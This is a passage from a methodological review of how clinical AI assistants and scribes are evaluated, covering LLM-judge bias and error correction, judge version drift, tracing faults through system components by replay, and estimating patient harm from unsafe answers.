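| Treatment | 12.7% | 21.5% | 19.1% |

A judge can agree with noisy raters more than they agree with each other without being accurate at all, so this result does not show that the models were at least as accurate as the physicians. Suppose half of all notes are short, and physicians see an error in 70% of the short notes and 20% of the long ones, regardless of the care the patient received. Kappa between two such physicians is about 0.25. A judge that used only the length of the note, and marked all the short notes and only those as containing errors, would have a kappa of 0.5 with each physician. Its agreement is higher because it shares the physicians' bias against short notes but adds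 no random variation.

The models may have found larger benefits than the physicians did for either of two reasons. They may have been better judges, since random errors shrink a measured difference and a more consistent rater should find a larger one. Alternatively, they may have given more credit than the physicians did for the missing details that the tool prompted clinicians to add to their notes, even where care was no better. The gap between the models and the physicians was widest for history-taking, where a fuller note matters most, but this fits both explanations.

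The models could rate every note instead of a sample, so their intervals were much narrower. For treatment errors, GPT-4.1's interval ran from 19.4% to 23.7%, less than half the width of the physicians' interval. But this interval doesn't account for any bias in the judge.

The tool ran on GPT-4o, so OpenAI had developed both the tool and the judges. Models from the same developer may favor similar content in notes, and clinicians with the tool had revised their notes in response to one of those models. Korom and colleagues could check whether this affected the ratings by having another developer's model rate the same notes. They could also add irrelevant detail to some notes and see whether the ratings improve.

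### Judges that favour their own developer's models

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of favouritism directly. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 real questions from US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written them. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

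All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Judges favoured the two answers from their own developer by 1.27 places, but that average includes the judge's own answer, so it doesn't show how much a judge favours its developer's other model. Removing the scoring criteria made almost no difference. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%, which suggests that they respond to a familiar style or way of reasoning. Judges also preferred longer answers, ranking an answer twice as long 1.31 places higher on average.

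A safety review usually determines whether an answer is acceptable, not which of eight is best, and a judge's scores can show the opposite bias from its rankings. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did but scored them 0.75 points lower on a scale from 0 to 5, perhaps because it scores everything harshly. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored its own answers 0.67 points higher than the other judges did. An operator therefore can't assume that a judge related to the model under review will be too lenient, and has to measure the judge's errors against clinicians' labels.

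Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review, so their results don't show which judges were right. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) compared model judges with medical specialists. The judges and specialists mostly agreed on the best AI system but differed on the others. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so strongly that its rankings correlated negatively with the specialists' (−0.2).

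Adding a judge from another developer helps with self-preference, but two judges can still make the same mistakes, so their agreement is not a substitute for a human check. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), a study of health chatbots, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M agreed with each other but not with human raters. Both models tended to overlook missing information, subtle factual errors and poor use of the local language.

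### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

If the team knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the rate that the judge reports. The judge flags some unsafe conversations correctly and some safe ones by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

flagged rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

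Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model judges, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from a separate set of conversations that people have labelled. This set can include more unsafe conversations than a random sample would, which makes the estimate of sensitivity more precise.

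In the random check of the Ash audit, the judge flagged 11 of 600 sessions, or 1.83%. Its specificity was 99.16% and its estimated sensitivity was 100%:

true rate = (0.0183 + 0.9916 − 1) ÷ (1 + 0.9916 − 1) = 0.0099 ÷ 0.9916 = 1.0%

This only confirms the arithmetic, because the sensitivity and specificity come from the same 600 sessions, in which clinicians had already found six cases. The formula becomes useful when the judge reads sessions that no clinician has labelled. Suppose it flags 1.83% of a new month's sessions. Stamatis and colleagues report intervals of 54.1% to 100% for sensitivity and 98.1% to 99.7% for specificity, which allow very different answers:

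| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 99.16% | 1.0% |
| 54.1% | 99.16% | 1.9% |
| 54.1% | 99.7% | 2.9% |
| 100% | 98.1% | Below zero |

If sensitivity is 54.1%, the estimate nearly doubles. If specificity is 98.1%, the judge would be expected to flag 1.9% of risk-free sessions by mistake. That is more than the total share of sessions it flagged, so the formula gives a negative rate, and the data are consistent with there being almost no real cases.

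The judge flagged 482 of the audit's 20,000 sessions (2.41%) in at least three runs, a higher share than in the random check. Applying the correction formula gives an estimated true rate of 1.6%, or about 316 at-risk sessions, compared with about 200 based on the six confirmed cases alone. Both estimates are well within the margin of error.

The extreme values in the table are unlikely to occur together, so combining them exaggerates the uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to compare peer reviewers' comments, calculates a proper interval by simulation. The researchers drew a random set of papers from their sample, with repeats allowed, drew values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the range that chance could produce, and applied the formula. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results. A team reviewing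 chatbot conversations would draw users instead of papers, which would also account for several conversations coming from one person.

An uncertainty interval cannot make up for a very poor judge. As sensitivity + specificity − 1 approaches zero, small errors in either figure cause very large changes in the corrected rate, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge in a commercial service that recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. A report of zero failures from such a judge is almost no evidence about the true rate.

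The correction also assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of errors in the new conversations as in the labelled ones. A judge tested on one assistant's answers may be more lenient with answers from its own developer's model. It may also catch obvious dangers in a test set but miss subtler ones in real use.

### Rating 1.5 million Claude conversations

Some reviews cover far more conversations than people could read. For their study of disempowerment, Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,499,397 conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical requests, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three covered the potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and four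 covered circumstances that might increase the danger, such as the user's vulnerability.

| Finding | Share of all conversations |
|---|---:|
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
| Severe vulnerability of the user | about 0.3% |
| Signs that the user had adopted or acted on a distorted view | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had taken actions at odds with their values | 0.018% |

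Claude Opus 4.5 rated about 5% of conversations about health and wellness as having moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions. The share was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle and under 1% for software development.

For privacy reasons, no human read any of the 1.5 million conversations. The researchers tested the judge on 50 other conversations, which users had submitted with feedback. One person rated each conversation on all seven questions. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating in 74.3% of the 350 cases and was within one level in 96.3%. On a four-level scale, random ratings would be within one level 62.5% of the time. Agreement within one level also treats "moderate" and "severe" as a match, although the headline figures include only severe cases.

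This test is too small to support a rate of 0.076%, or about 1,140 conversations. If the judge wrongly gave a severe rating to just 1% of the 110,233 conversations it read, those errors alone would account for about 1,100. The test could not rule out such an error rate because it had only 50 ratings per question. Even with no false alarms in 50 ratings, the true rate could be as high as 6% by the rule of three.

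In a test on 5,000 conversations with feedback, the first model also discarded 12% of those that Claude Opus 4.5 rated moderate or severe on any question. That would make the published rates somewhat too low. Because the test compared one Claude model with another, it could not detect cases that both had missed. The judge and the assistant it rated were also both Claude models, which raises the same concern about favouritism as with the Penda graders.

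The differences between topics are probably more reliable than the rates themselves, since false alarms would have to be much more common in conversations about relationships than in ones about software to explain an eightfold gap. That is possible, because personal conversations contain more of the language the judge looks for. To check the severe rate, two people could read 200 conversations rated severe, all from users who had consented to the review. This would estimate the share of correct ratings to within about 7 percentage points.

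### When the judge or the conversations change

A judge that passes its test may become unreliable when its developer updates the model, which can happen without notice. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) replaced three judges with newer versions and had them score machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen judge was more lenient than the old one. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of proposals the same score but wrote a different, specific explanation for each, so someone who read only the explanations might not have noticed the problem.

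Zhang and Yang suggest testing a new version of the judge model with about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples before using it. If the scores have all shifted in one direction, the team can recalibrate them. If the examples now rank in a different order, the team has to rate the old material again. If the judge no longer distinguishes good examples from bad ones, the team should not use the new version.

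A fixed set also helps show whether a sudden rise in the reported rate of unsafe answers comes from a worse assistant or a changed judge. Li has the current judge keep rating old examples that people have labelled. Changes to the assistant can't affect those examples, so if the judge's ratings of them shift, the judge must have changed. The method detected an unannounced change of judge in all 60 test runs. Li also tested the common practice of checking for a significant difference every time a new result arrives. It raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed, because each extra check adds another chance of one.

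But old examples can't reveal every problem. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that even an unchanged judge can lose agreement with humans when users start asking about different things. A judge tested on questions about adults may do badly when many parents start asking about their children, while still rating the old examples perfectly. To catch this, people have to keep labelling new conversations. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026), which comes from outside health care, human raters check about 300 new outputs a week, including some that the judge approved and some that it rejected. A health operator could have clinicians do the same, with extra weight on new topics and new groups of users.

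## Telling model errors from faults elsewhere in the system

A clinician or a model judge can identify an unsafe answer without identifying its cause. Engineers need to know the cause before they can fix the problem. For example, if the system doesn't pass a child's weight to the model, a better model won't help.

### Following one answer through the system

Suppose a nurse asks an assistant how much paracetamol to give a two-year-old who weighs 12 kilograms, and the child receives about twice the usual dose. Any of these faults could have caused the overdose or let it through:

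| Point in the system | Fault | Where the log shows it |
|---|---|---|
| User input | The nurse types 21 kilograms instead of 12 | Her entry differs from the scale's reading |
| Stored data | The record contains an older sibling's weight | The weight carries another patient's number |
| Retrieval | The search returns a dosing table for older children | The identifier of the retrieved document |
| Prompt | The template drops the unit from a weight in pounds | The full text sent to the model |
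| Model | The model has the right weight and table but multiplies wrongly | A correct prompt followed by a wrong reply |
| Filter | The dose check uses the adult maximum | A "pass" beside an excessive dose |
| Display | The screen shows the answer for the previous patient | The displayed text differs from the reply |
| Human action | The nurse reads the right dose but measures out double | The treatment record differs from the advice |

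If an assistant recommends too much paracetamol, the model may have multiplied wrongly, or another part of the system may have dropped a unit. Only the first is a model error, but a doctor who reads just the final answer can't tell which happened.

Reviewers with a full log can start by looking for the earliest entry that is wrong, but fixing that fault might not be the only repair that works. A stronger model might have noticed that 26 kilograms is implausible for a two-year-old and asked about the unit, so replacing the model could also have prevented the error. The clinic should still repair the prompt template, because the next model may not notice.

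### AI scribes

An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Speech recognition transcribes the audio and labels the speakers, a language model drafts the note from the transcript, and the clinician edits and signs it. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) points out that the language model works mainly from the transcript, so errors in the transcript carry over into the note.

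Each stage of producing a clinical note with an AI scribe has its own typical faults. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a scribe that transcribed the stomach medicine pantoprazole as "plantenzorg", Dutch for "plant care". Speaker labels can be wrong even when the words are transcribed correctly. According to *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, such an error can turn a clinician's question into something the patient reported, or a relative's illness into the patient's own. The drafting model can reverse the meaning of a correct transcript, for example by listing a symptom the patient denied. The clinician can overlook any of these errors or add a new one while editing.

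Reviewers of an AI scribe find the stage at fault by comparing the recording with the transcript, the transcript with the draft, and the draft with the signed note. The stages don't always fail together. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* rated the transcripts and notes of six products separately. One product had a good transcript and an excellent note, while another had an excellent transcript and a good note.

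In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. Two scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. In one consultation the clinician withdrew a treatment aloud, and two scribes recorded it as given. One scribe received transcripts instead of audio, so its speech recognition can't have caused the faults in its notes.

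None of the three products had a patient record to draw on. Excluding invented identities and dates, which a record would have supplied, lowers the rate to 24.8%. Some of the failures therefore came from how the researchers connected the products, and may never occur in a clinic that supplies the record. The count also depends on the instruction given to the reviewing model, which confirmed 9.3% of a subset of candidate errors under a strict instruction and 79.0% of the same subset under a lenient one.

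Errors in real visits are harder to trace to a particular stage of the system. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied comments from doctors who used a scribe at the University of California, San Francisco. Of 390 comments that might concern safety, 72 were about medication errors and 37 about confusion over who had said what or who was present. The doctors were commenting on the draft note, so a wrong dose could have come from the transcript or from the drafting model. Doctors commented on only 0.93% of 50,123 visits, and Dai and colleagues note that doctors may correct an error without reporting it.

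A reviewer who has only signed clinical notes can't tell whether the AI scribe or the clinician introduced an error. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that clinicians edited most drafts before signing, most heavily in the assessment and plan. Errors that clinicians corrected won't appear in the signed notes, so the reviewer will miss those too.

### Where the Kenyan errors came from

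Agweyu and colleagues sorted the 50 hallucinations in their Kenyan review by type. Fourteen involved misread drug names or abbreviations, such as the wrong expansion of "FGC", and eight involved measurements, such as the oxygen reading that is normal at Nairobi's altitude. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which nobody had adapted to Kenya or supplied with national guidelines, so missing context may explain these errors just as well as a weakness in the model would. Penda could test this by adding the altitude and a list of local abbreviations to the patient's data and rerunning the affected visits.

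In another case, the assistant's advice reflected the wording of its prompt instead of the patient's needs. This fault can recur in any visit because every request for that kind of advice uses the same prompt. Engineers could search all the stored replies for phrases from the prompt to see how often it happened.

Advice was often inappropriate because the assistant suggested tests that the clinics didn't offer or medicines that weren't on local lists. Supplying local guidelines is an obvious remedy, and the prompt for Penda's next version included a summary of them and information about the clinics. That version also ran automatically and gave colour-coded alerts, so a difference in error rates between the versions would not show that the guidelines were responsible.

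A label for the type of error doesn't show what caused it. The evaluators found an inappropriate medicine in 54 of the 115 potentially harmful replies. In these cases, the model may have chosen badly, or it may have lacked a fact that nobody had recorded, such as an allergy.

### Did clinicians follow harmful advice more readily?

The most worrying claim in the Kenyan review is that at the last step, human action, clinicians were much more likely to act on the assistant's harmful advice than on its beneficial advice. Harmful advice appeared in the final note in 67 of 115 cases (58%), fully in 25 and partly in 42. Clinicians used the assistant's advice to reduce a risk in their own first note in 118 visits, which Agweyu and colleagues give as 22% of the cases with beneficial advice.

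The 22% seems slightly too low. It matches 118 divided by 538, which is the sum of 118 and the 420 visits in which clinicians continued with a risky plan. But the assistant had given explicit helpful guidance in only 362 of those 420 visits, so the share should be 118 of 480, or 25%.

A more serious problem is that the two percentages measure different things. Helpful advice counts as adopted only if the clinician changes the note, whereas harmful advice counts if it appears in the final note, even if the clinician changed nothing. For example, if a clinician has already prescribed an unnecessary antibiotic and the assistant endorses it, the clinician can "adopt" the harmful advice by doing nothing. The audit of the 37 major concerns suggests that this was common, because most of them were omissions such as this one.

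Removing such endorsements from both the 67 and the 115 shows how much they could matter:

| Endorsements of existing errors | New harmful advice | Adopted | Share adopted |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 115 | 67 | 58% |
| 20 | 95 | 47 | 49% |
| 37 | 78 | 30 | 38% |
| 51 | 64 | 16 | 25% |

Even if all 37 major concerns were endorsements that stayed in the final note, clinicians would still have adopted 38% of the new harmful advice. The gap disappears only if 51 of the 67 adopted cases were errors the clinician had already made. That is possible, since the audit did not cover the 78 minor concerns, but 51 of 67 would be a very large share. The claim that clinicians favoured harmful advice is therefore plausible, but much less secure than it appears from the 58% and 22% figures.

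Researchers could check this with the published evaluation data. The evaluators attributed a revision to the assistant only if it matched the assistant's advice and differed from the first note. If the final note contained the harmful advice but the evaluators recorded no such revision, the clinician had probably made the error first. As Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge, the review can't show what clinicians were thinking. The record looks the same whether a clinician prescribed a drug because of the assistant or was about to prescribe it anyway.

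### Faults in timing and display

Some faults don't appear in the text. The later version of Penda's tool checked the notes whenever a clinician left certain fields. During testing, staff found that dismissing a red alert about an earlier part of the visit also counted as leaving a field. The tool then checked the note the clinician was still writing and could raise another red alert because the note was incomplete. Korom and colleagues describe a cycle of pop-ups that made no clinical sense. The model was right that the note was incomplete, and the engineers fixed the problem by changing the trigger.

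Penda's staff found another fault only after the launch, when they watched clinicians at work. Response times rose sharply with the number of simultaneous requests, so advice often arrived too late. Engineers rewrote the code and brought the average response time below three seconds. A doctor reading the stored answers would have found nothing wrong, because the fault was visible only in the delay between the request and the display of the answer.

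Penda could separate the quality of the alerts from their effect because half the clinicians had the tool in shadow mode, which logged its answers but hid them. It calculated the "left in red" rate for both groups, which was the share of visits in which at least one part was still red when last checked. After a month, the rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the alerts than among those who could not.

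Penda's staff read the red alerts and found them generally sound, so the problem was in how clinicians responded to them. Changing the model would probably have done little. If the alerts had been poor, clinicians would have been right to ignore them. Penda coached clinicians and gave each one feedback on how often they ignored red alerts, and the rate then fell substantially.

Shadow mode can't reveal faults in a tool's display, because the tool shows nothing. But it lets an operator test a new prompt or model on current visits without exposing patients to the tool's mistakes.

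### Errors of context and errors of knowledge

For their study of NHS patients' medicines, Normand and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on past records. Nobody used its advice to treat a patient, so faults in a live display or in how clinicians respond could not arise. The researchers sorted the model's 178 failures into five patterns:

| Pattern | Failures | Example |
|---|---:|---|
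| Overconfidence | 51 | Advising a change without first checking whether old information still applied |
| Ignoring the individual patient | 49 | Restarting every heart medicine for a frail 80-year-old who had stopped them nine months earlier |
| Misunderstanding local practice | 30 | Treating two strengths of ramipril as a duplicate when the patient needed both to make up the dose |
| Factual error | 25 | Claiming that a heart medicine contained an opioid |
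| Unsafe order of steps | 23 | Stopping a contraceptive before arranging another |

Normand and colleagues count only the 25 factual errors as failures of knowledge (14%) and the other 153 as failures to reason about context (86%). But they also describe the 30 misunderstandings of local practice, which they count as context failures, as a gap in the model's basic knowledge. Counting those 30 as knowledge failures would raise the knowledge share to 31%, and context failures would then outnumber knowledge failures by about two to one instead of six to one.

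A failure labelled "context" isn't necessarily the fault of the model alone. The records contained only coded entries, without the free text in which a doctor might explain that a patient had chosen comfort over long-term prevention, so the model couldn't take such a decision into account. The 80-year-old's record did mention frailty, however, which was at least some reason for caution. Running the model on the same patients again with the doctor's notes included would show how many of these failures come from missing data.

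In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of the surrounding system by giving 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions. The models answered from memory, with a clinician's explanation supporting the right answer, with that explanation plus a distracting sentence, with material from either of two kinds of search, or with as much retrieved text as would fit.

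| Outcome | Variation explained by condition | Variation explained by model family |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 43% | 9% |
| High-risk errors | 45% | 8% |
| Confident, dangerous errors | 38% | 17% |

With the clinician's explanation, high-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6% on average. Adding one distracting sentence raised them to 3.5%. A developer who compares only models would miss effects of this size.

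The comparison favours the deployment condition, though, because the clinicians knew the correct answer when they wrote the explanations. Average accuracy ranged from 73.5% to 94.1% across all six conditions, but only from 73.5% to 78.1% across the four without such help. "Model family" also groups small and large models from the same series, so it leaves out much of the difference between models.

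In the NHS study, changing the model while keeping the rest of the system the same made a large difference. On an automatic score from 0 to 1, gpt-oss-120b averaged 0.459 and Google's Gemma 3 27B averaged 0.196 on the same task. The radiology result is a good reason to check the data and the search before blaming the model, but it does not show that the model is unimportant.

### Testing a suspected cause by replay

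Reviewers who read a log can find something wrong shortly before an error and take it for the cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that no one can separate a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure by reading the transcript alone. Replay tests the suspicion:

1. Freeze the logged input, including the full prompt, retrieved documents, settings and model version.
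2. Run it unchanged several times and count the wrong answers.
3. Change one component and run it the same number of times.
4. Rate all the answers without knowing which version produced them.
5. Subtract the error rate after the change from the rate before it.

For example, a clinic's software might fail to pass on a child's weight, so that the assistant guesses one from the child's age. Engineers run the original input 20 times and get a wrong dose 18 times. They add the missing weight, run it another 20 times and get one wrong dose:

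effect of the missing weight = 18/20 − 1/20 = 90% − 5% = 85 percentage points

The exact 95% intervals for the error rate are about 68% to 99% without the weight and 0.1% to 25% with it, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference. The remaining error may come from the model or from another fault. As a control, engineers can add an irrelevant line of the same length, such as the clinic's telephone number. If this line also reduced the errors, the weight itself would not explain the improvement.

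Repetition matters because the assistant gave the right dose in two of the 20 original runs, so an engineer who made a useless change and ran the input once would have a 10% chance of seeing the right dose. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as causal if at least one of several replacements turns failure into success. That rule is sound if everything after the replaced step is code that always gives the same result. But if the assistant is right 10% of the time whatever the step contains, five replacements of an irrelevant step would produce at least one success 41% of the time.

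Engineers need more runs to detect smaller effects. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 15%, they would need about 120 runs of each version. At half a US cent per answer, as in the Kenyan clinics, those 240 or so runs would cost about $1.20. Rating the answers costs far more, unless software can check them, as it can with a dose.

### When either of two repairs works

Replay doesn't always identify one cause. Suppose a patient is allergic to penicillin, but the data feed leaves the allergy out of the prompt, and someone has switched off the filter that checks prescriptions against the allergy list. Engineers test all four combinations:

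| Data feed | Filter | Answers recommending penicillin that reach the clinician |
|---|---|---:|
| Faulty | Off | 18 of 20 |
| Repaired | Off | 1 of 20 |
| Faulty | On | 1 of 20 |
| Repaired | On | 0 of 20 |

Repairing the feed alone lowers the error rate by 85 points, and so does switching on the filter alone. The two effects add up to 170 points, although there were only 90 to explain. The failure required both faults, so it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause.

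Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, divides the responsibility with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a component's effect over every order in which the faults could occur. If the feed fails while the filter works, the rate rises from 0% to 5%. If the filter is already off, the feed's failure raises it from 5% to 90%:

share of the data feed = (5 + 85) ÷ 2 = 45 percentage points

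The filter's share is also 45, so the two shares now add up to 90. Shah tested the method on an artificial system in which two steps had to fail together. The method gave those steps almost equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45, and gave a third step a share close to zero.

Other definitions attribute a failure to a single component, but they differ on which one. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the component that made the earliest mistake whose correction would have prevented the failure, which here is the data feed. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to a later check if that check was meant to catch the mistake, which here is the filter. Neither choice is adequate for assigning repairs. The clinic should repair both components, because the feed may leave out other facts and the filter protects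 patients from other errors.

A fault is easier to miss when two components share it. If the search returns an outdated dosing table and the prompt contains the same outdated dose, fixing only one leaves the error in place. Engineers who change one component at a time would conclude that neither matters. When no single change helps, they need to try changing components in pairs.

### When replay is unreliable or impossible

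A replay is only informative if it recreates the original conditions. If the provider has updated the model without telling anyone, the same input tests a different system. If the error then doesn't recur, engineers can't tell whether the update fixed it or the error was rare to begin with. Operators should therefore record the model version and replay errors soon after finding them. They can't always record the version, though, because some products don't disclose it. None of the three scribes that Fox and colleagues tested came with a version identifier.

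One successful rerun does little to rule out a model error, because a model's output can vary from run to run. Shah notes that hosted models can give different outputs even with the randomness setting at zero, partly because the provider processes requests in batches of varying size. In about 37% of repeated runs in the NHS study, the model flagged a patient it had first passed.

Copies restored from the same saved state can match each other and still differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, and continued from each using a fixed program instead of a language model. The restored copies differed from the original run in nine states when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 states when it was 20%. Yet five copies of the same state always matched one another. The saved files had left out the program's position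 in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position removed every difference. Engineers should therefore compare unchanged replays with the original run, not only with each other.

Rebuilding a conversation from memory or a summary is even less reliable. In *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations*, Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues (2025) turned 7,010 mistakes from simulated consultations into short single questions and put them to Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. At least one of the two repeated the mistake in only 48.4% of cases, even though the procedure could make a question harder if both models first got it right. The missing context isn't the only possible explanation, because other models had taken part in the original consultations. Still, if a summary doesn't reproduce an error, that is poor evidence that the fault has gone.

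Incomplete logs are a more basic obstacle to finding the source of a failure. Chen and colleagues examined 184 failures by groups of cooperating models for which the logs contained only the models' outputs. In at least 21% of these cases, a developer could not reliably identify the source. Reviewers who see only a chatbot's final message have even less evidence, and they may well blame the model because its words are all they can see.

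Replay also can't reproduce how people would have responded to a different output. Engineers can show a nurse a corrected alert tomorrow, but she will have a different patient and will remember the last one. In a longer conversation, the user's next message depends on the assistant's reply, so changing an early reply makes the rest of the log unusable for replay. Testing for faults in how output is displayed and how people act on it requires an experiment with real users, such as Penda's comparison of clinicians who saw the alerts with clinicians who didn't.

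### Letting a model find the fault

Reading long logs is slow. For their test set, Zhang and colleagues had three experts label the same 184 failures, which took about 84 hours in total. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Researchers have therefore tried giving the log to a language model and asking where the failure began. Most of this work concerns agents, which are language models that carry out a task in many steps and often work in teams. The table shows how often a model named the right agent or component, and the right step:

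| Test | Right component | Right step |
|---|---:|---:|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full logs | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full logs and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Full logs nearly doubled the share of correctly identified steps. Letting the model rerun parts of the task added only three points, so a clinic with a limited budget should improve its logs before it builds a replay system. The comparison assumes that the experts' labels are right. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement.

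Newer models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divided the 2025 test set into short logs, averaging nine steps, and long logs, averaging 29. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 named the right component in 67% of the short logs and 82% of the long ones. It found the right step in 51% of the short logs and 36% of the long ones. The published percentages for the long logs are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that there were only 28 of them. If so, the confidence interval around the 36% runs from roughly 19% to 56%.

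A model that names the right component in four cases out of five is useful for deciding which engineer should look at a failure first. It can't replace the replay, because in the fifth case the engineer would start with the wrong component and might try to fix something that was working. The figures also come from agents doing general tasks such as web research, so they may not apply to a clinic's data feeds and filters.

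Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small open models. On the short logs, the classifier for one Qwen model found the right step in 48% of cases, compared with 14% for the best way of asking the model directly. An operator could use this method only with access to the model's internals and a set of failures labelled by people.

Researchers can get more reliable labels by creating the failures themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes a test set, Who&When Pro, whose makers inserted one error into a successful run and kept the case only if the run then failed. This gave them 12,326 failures with known causes. A clinic could take past visits where the assistant's advice was sound, remove the unit from the weight, and run the assistant again. It would keep the visits where the dose then came out wrong and count how often its reviewers, or a model, traced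 the error to the missing unit.

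## Whether an unsafe answer led to harm

Suppose the doctor in the invented case confirms that the assistant recommended double the usual dose of paracetamol for the two-year-old. The nurse may have noticed and given the right amount. If she didn't, one double dose would probably have done no damage, although several days of them could have injured the child's liver. The number of unsafe answers at a clinic can therefore be much higher than the number of injured patients, and a review has to state which of several things it is counting:

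| What the review counts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| An unsafe answer | The conversation and a clinician's judgement of it |
| An answer unsafe for this user | The user's illnesses, medicines and circumstances as well |
| An answer the user acted on | A prescription, a treatment record or a later account from the user |
| An injury | A health record or examination, and grounds for thinking that better advice would have prevented the injury |

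In the Kenyan retrospective review by Agweyu and colleagues, potentially harmful advice reached the final note in 67 visits, and follow-up checks found no injuries. But a prescription in a note doesn't prove that the patient took the medicine. Even if the checks would have caught every injury, finding none among 67 patients is compatible with an injury rate of up to 4.5%, by the rule of three.

### The donated ChatGPT histories

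Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied the first two questions with the chat histories they had collected from 1,252 donors in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The histories contained 202,590 conversations with ChatGPT between December 2022 and February 2026. The researchers grouped the conversations by topic and used GPT-4o-mini to label what the user wanted in each message in the health-related groups. That left 15,555 health conversations from 754 people.

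The researchers then used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as a judge to rate ChatGPT's replies, so that OpenAI's models would not rate each other. For each reply, the judge was given the previous five exchanges and scored the likelihood of harm, its severity, and the reply's safeguards, such as warnings or advice to see a doctor. It combined these into an overall score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). Each conversation received the score of its worst reply, and the researchers counted a score of 3 or lower as high-risk.

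Most conversations scored well, with a median of 6, but about 22% were high-risk. The high-risk rate was 40% to 48% for questions about a particular condition and its care, compared with 8% to 12% for general health information. In one high-risk conversation, ChatGPT offered to manage weight gain for a severely malnourished user without suggesting they see a doctor. In another, it listed only harmless causes for chest pain during exertion.

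For the second rating, GPT-5-mini collected lasting facts about each user, such as a chronic illness or money problems, from their earlier conversations. The judge then rated the replies again for that particular user.

| | India | Brazil | Nigeria | Pakistan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High-risk, all health conversations | 21.5% | 22.3% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| High-risk, conversations with an earlier history, rated without it | 29.3% | 26.1% | 38.3% | 36.5% |
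| High-risk, same conversations, rated with the history | 44.4% | 42.7% | 51.8% | 51.1% |
| Users with at least one high-risk conversation | 58.3% | 58.5% | 51.6% | 61.7% |

Showing the judge the history raised the share of conversations it rated high-risk by 13 to 17 percentage points. This increase cannot be added to the overall 22%, because the second rating covered only 5,657 conversations by 427 people who had already revealed something relevant. The judge rated 29% of those conversations high-risk without the history and 45% with it.

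Ratings of fitness advice changed most, from 28–38% high-risk to 55–68%. In one conversation, ChatGPT encouraged a user to become closer to a relative. The judge first gave this the best possible score, then the worst when it was told that the relative had abused the user in childhood.

Random inconsistency in the judge can't explain the increase, since it would have moved about as many conversations out of the high-risk group as into it. About 1,030 moved in and about 150 moved out. Bias in the judge's instructions is harder to rule out, because the second set asked whether each part of the user's profile created additional risk, and allowed the judge to subtract a point for vulnerable users or add one for users with strong resources.

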